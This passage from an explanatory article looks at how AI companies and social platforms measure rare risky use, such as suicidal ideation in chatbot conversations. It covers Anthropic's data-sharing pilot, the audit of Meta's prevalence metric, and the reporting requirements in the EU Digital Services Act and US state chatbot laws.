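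Anyone can now download the outputs that the partners received, but neither the partners nor the public can check the labels behind them. No partner saw a Claude conversation, so none could confirm that Claude had labelled the conversations correctly, that the sample was random, or that a redacted cluster described a way around the safeguards. There's no particular reason to suspect that Anthropic misled anyone, but the partners couldn't have detected an honest mistake either. The pilot also didn't audit Anthropic's earlier figures, such as the 2.9% for affective use.

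The samples excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and METR's included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Each study drew a separate sample and didn't follow users over time, so outsiders still can't tell how many people affected one week are affected again the next.

Privacy is the main reason for not letting researchers read the conversations. Anthropic gave the clusters to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which would protect people better but hide more of the rare behaviour. For example, if 40 people in a sample showed signs of psychosis, a minimum of 50 could remove them from the results.

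A compromise would be to let a few vetted reviewers use the company's own computers to read several hundred flagged conversations, chosen at random from those of people who had agreed to this. The reviewers would soon notice if a third of the flags were wrong, though they couldn't establish the rate of a rare behaviour.

The pilot was also slow and took a lot of staff time. It began in February, and two of the three groups were still working on their write-ups when Anthropic described it in August. Expanding it to more researchers would be difficult. Even then it would cover only one company, and Longpre told Guo that no single company's report gives the full picture.

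### Meta's prevalence metric and its audit

Social media companies have dealt with similar problems for longer than AI companies. Meta defines prevalence as the share of content views on Facebook or Instagram that went to content breaking its rules. It samples views, has at least two people label each item, and brings in a third if they disagree. For very rare violations it publishes only an upper limit, which is more informative than a share that rounds to zero. For the last quarter of 2021, Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) put rule-breaking content about suicide and self-injury at no more than 0.05% of views on each platform.

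Outsiders have examined the metric twice. In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Plumb (2019) describes a review by experts in statistics, criminology and other fields, who had confidential details of Facebook's methods. The experts judged prevalence a reasonable measure and compared it to the way police measure crime. They also made 15 recommendations, and the company rejected a few as infeasible. Davy notes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the experts had asked for precision and recall. Meta began publishing data on its overall precision in late 2025.

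The second examination was an audit by the accounting firm EY, which covered the last quarter of 2021. A Meta manager wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* (Sarang) that "no company should grade its own homework." EY had access to the data and to dozens of employees, and it recalculated figures. It concluded that Meta had calculated its metrics fairly by Meta's own criteria.

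EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on whether Meta's reviewers had labelled content correctly. If Meta had defined hate speech so narrowly that hardly anything counted, its figure could still have passed. EY also warned that "different but acceptable measurement techniques can result in materially different measurements".

A similar audit of OpenAI's 0.01% figure would be useful. The auditor could confirm how many messages OpenAI sampled, whether it corrected for errors, and whether it measured anything else that it didn't publish. Clinicians would still have to judge whether the definition made sense.

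### What the law requires

Existing and proposed rules mostly specify what a company has to report and leave much of the definition to the company.

| Rule | What the company reports | Who defines a case |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Error rates of automated moderation and users' exposure to prohibited content | The law for illegal content, and the company for its own rules |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | Mostly the company |
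| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | Apparently the company, through its protocol |
| California AB 1988 (a bill) | Pauses in conversations after signs of a crisis | Partly the bill |
| Virginia commission's proposal | Crisis referrals, their circumstances and bad responses | Not yet settled |

The Digital Services Act requires online services to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when violations are rare. If one post in 10,000 breaks a rule, a program that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate. The Act also doesn't specify which data or human judgements companies should test against.

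The templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) require companies to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system and explain how they calculated them. Companies must also give a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to prohibited content, and disclose substantive changes in method. They must keep every version of a report public for at least five years.

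Davy argues that the Act asks for the wrong metrics, and calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless". The templates nominally address some of this criticism, but they ask for recall "for automatically removed content". A company can't calculate recall from removed content alone, because it also needs to know what it missed. The European Commission notes that the new format makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions different platforms make, but a higher number could mean more harmful content, stricter rules or better detection.

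These rules are starting to apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must assess risks, including harm to users' mental well-being, by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether the duties extend to ordinary chat.

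Designation also brings independent audits, which Zornetta (2026) considers one of the Act's most significant responses to unverifiable disclosures. But neither the audits nor the templates would automatically produce a figure for risky use. The templates cover content that breaks the law or the company's rules, and a message from a suicidal user usually breaks neither. Vetted researchers may be better able to produce one, since the Act lets them request data for research on systemic risks.

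California's law specifically covers chatbots but requires much less. From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe their protocols and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law doesn't define.

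The report will give a count without a denominator, because the law limits it to the listed items. An operator can't include its number of users or its classifier's error rates, although it could publish those elsewhere. Suppose one app reports 50,000 referrals and another of the same size reports 2,000. The first app might have more users in crisis, or it might show a hotline number whenever someone types the word "suicide". The second might be missing most of the people who need help.

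If the public treats a high count as a sign of a dangerous product, the easiest way for a company to improve its figure is to refer fewer people, which could lead to deaths. Requiring operators to publish their classifier's sensitivity alongside the count would weaken this incentive, because a company that missed many cases would have to disclose that.

A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes stronger requirements that are not in the enacted law. Operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance.

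Other states have built on California's approach. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The Oregon and Washington laws start on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Operators there will publish their referral counts online instead of sending them to a state agency, according to the law firm Miller Nash. In Oregon, they will also have to explain how clinical best practice guides the chatbot when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* gives the annual deadline as 31 December. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds meaningful differences in scope, requirements and enforcement between the laws in California, Oregon and Washington, so similar-looking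 counts may not be comparable.

Another California bill goes further towards defining a case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses a proposal to count a user's statement as a "credible crisis expression" if it reasonably indicates that they intend or want to harm themselves or others. Operators would have to judge this from context, not keywords alone, which should exclude the novelist with the suicidal narrator. A second such statement within 72 hours would pause the chatbot until a person had reviewed the conversation, and operators would report on these pauses every year from 2028. A count of pauses would miss someone who made one such statement a week.

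The bill would also keep California's existing definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs. The committee's analysis treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots, while an industry association opposes the definition as too broad. The outcome of that dispute could affect the published totals more than the definition of a crisis does, because it determines which companies have to report.

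Proposals from Virginia's commission, JCOTS, would make reports more informative. The commission suggests that companies report how many crisis referrals they made, under what conditions, and how often the chatbot responded inappropriately. Companies would also report users' complaints each year, following guidance from a state agency. After one year, the commission would evaluate the information's quality and recommend improvements.
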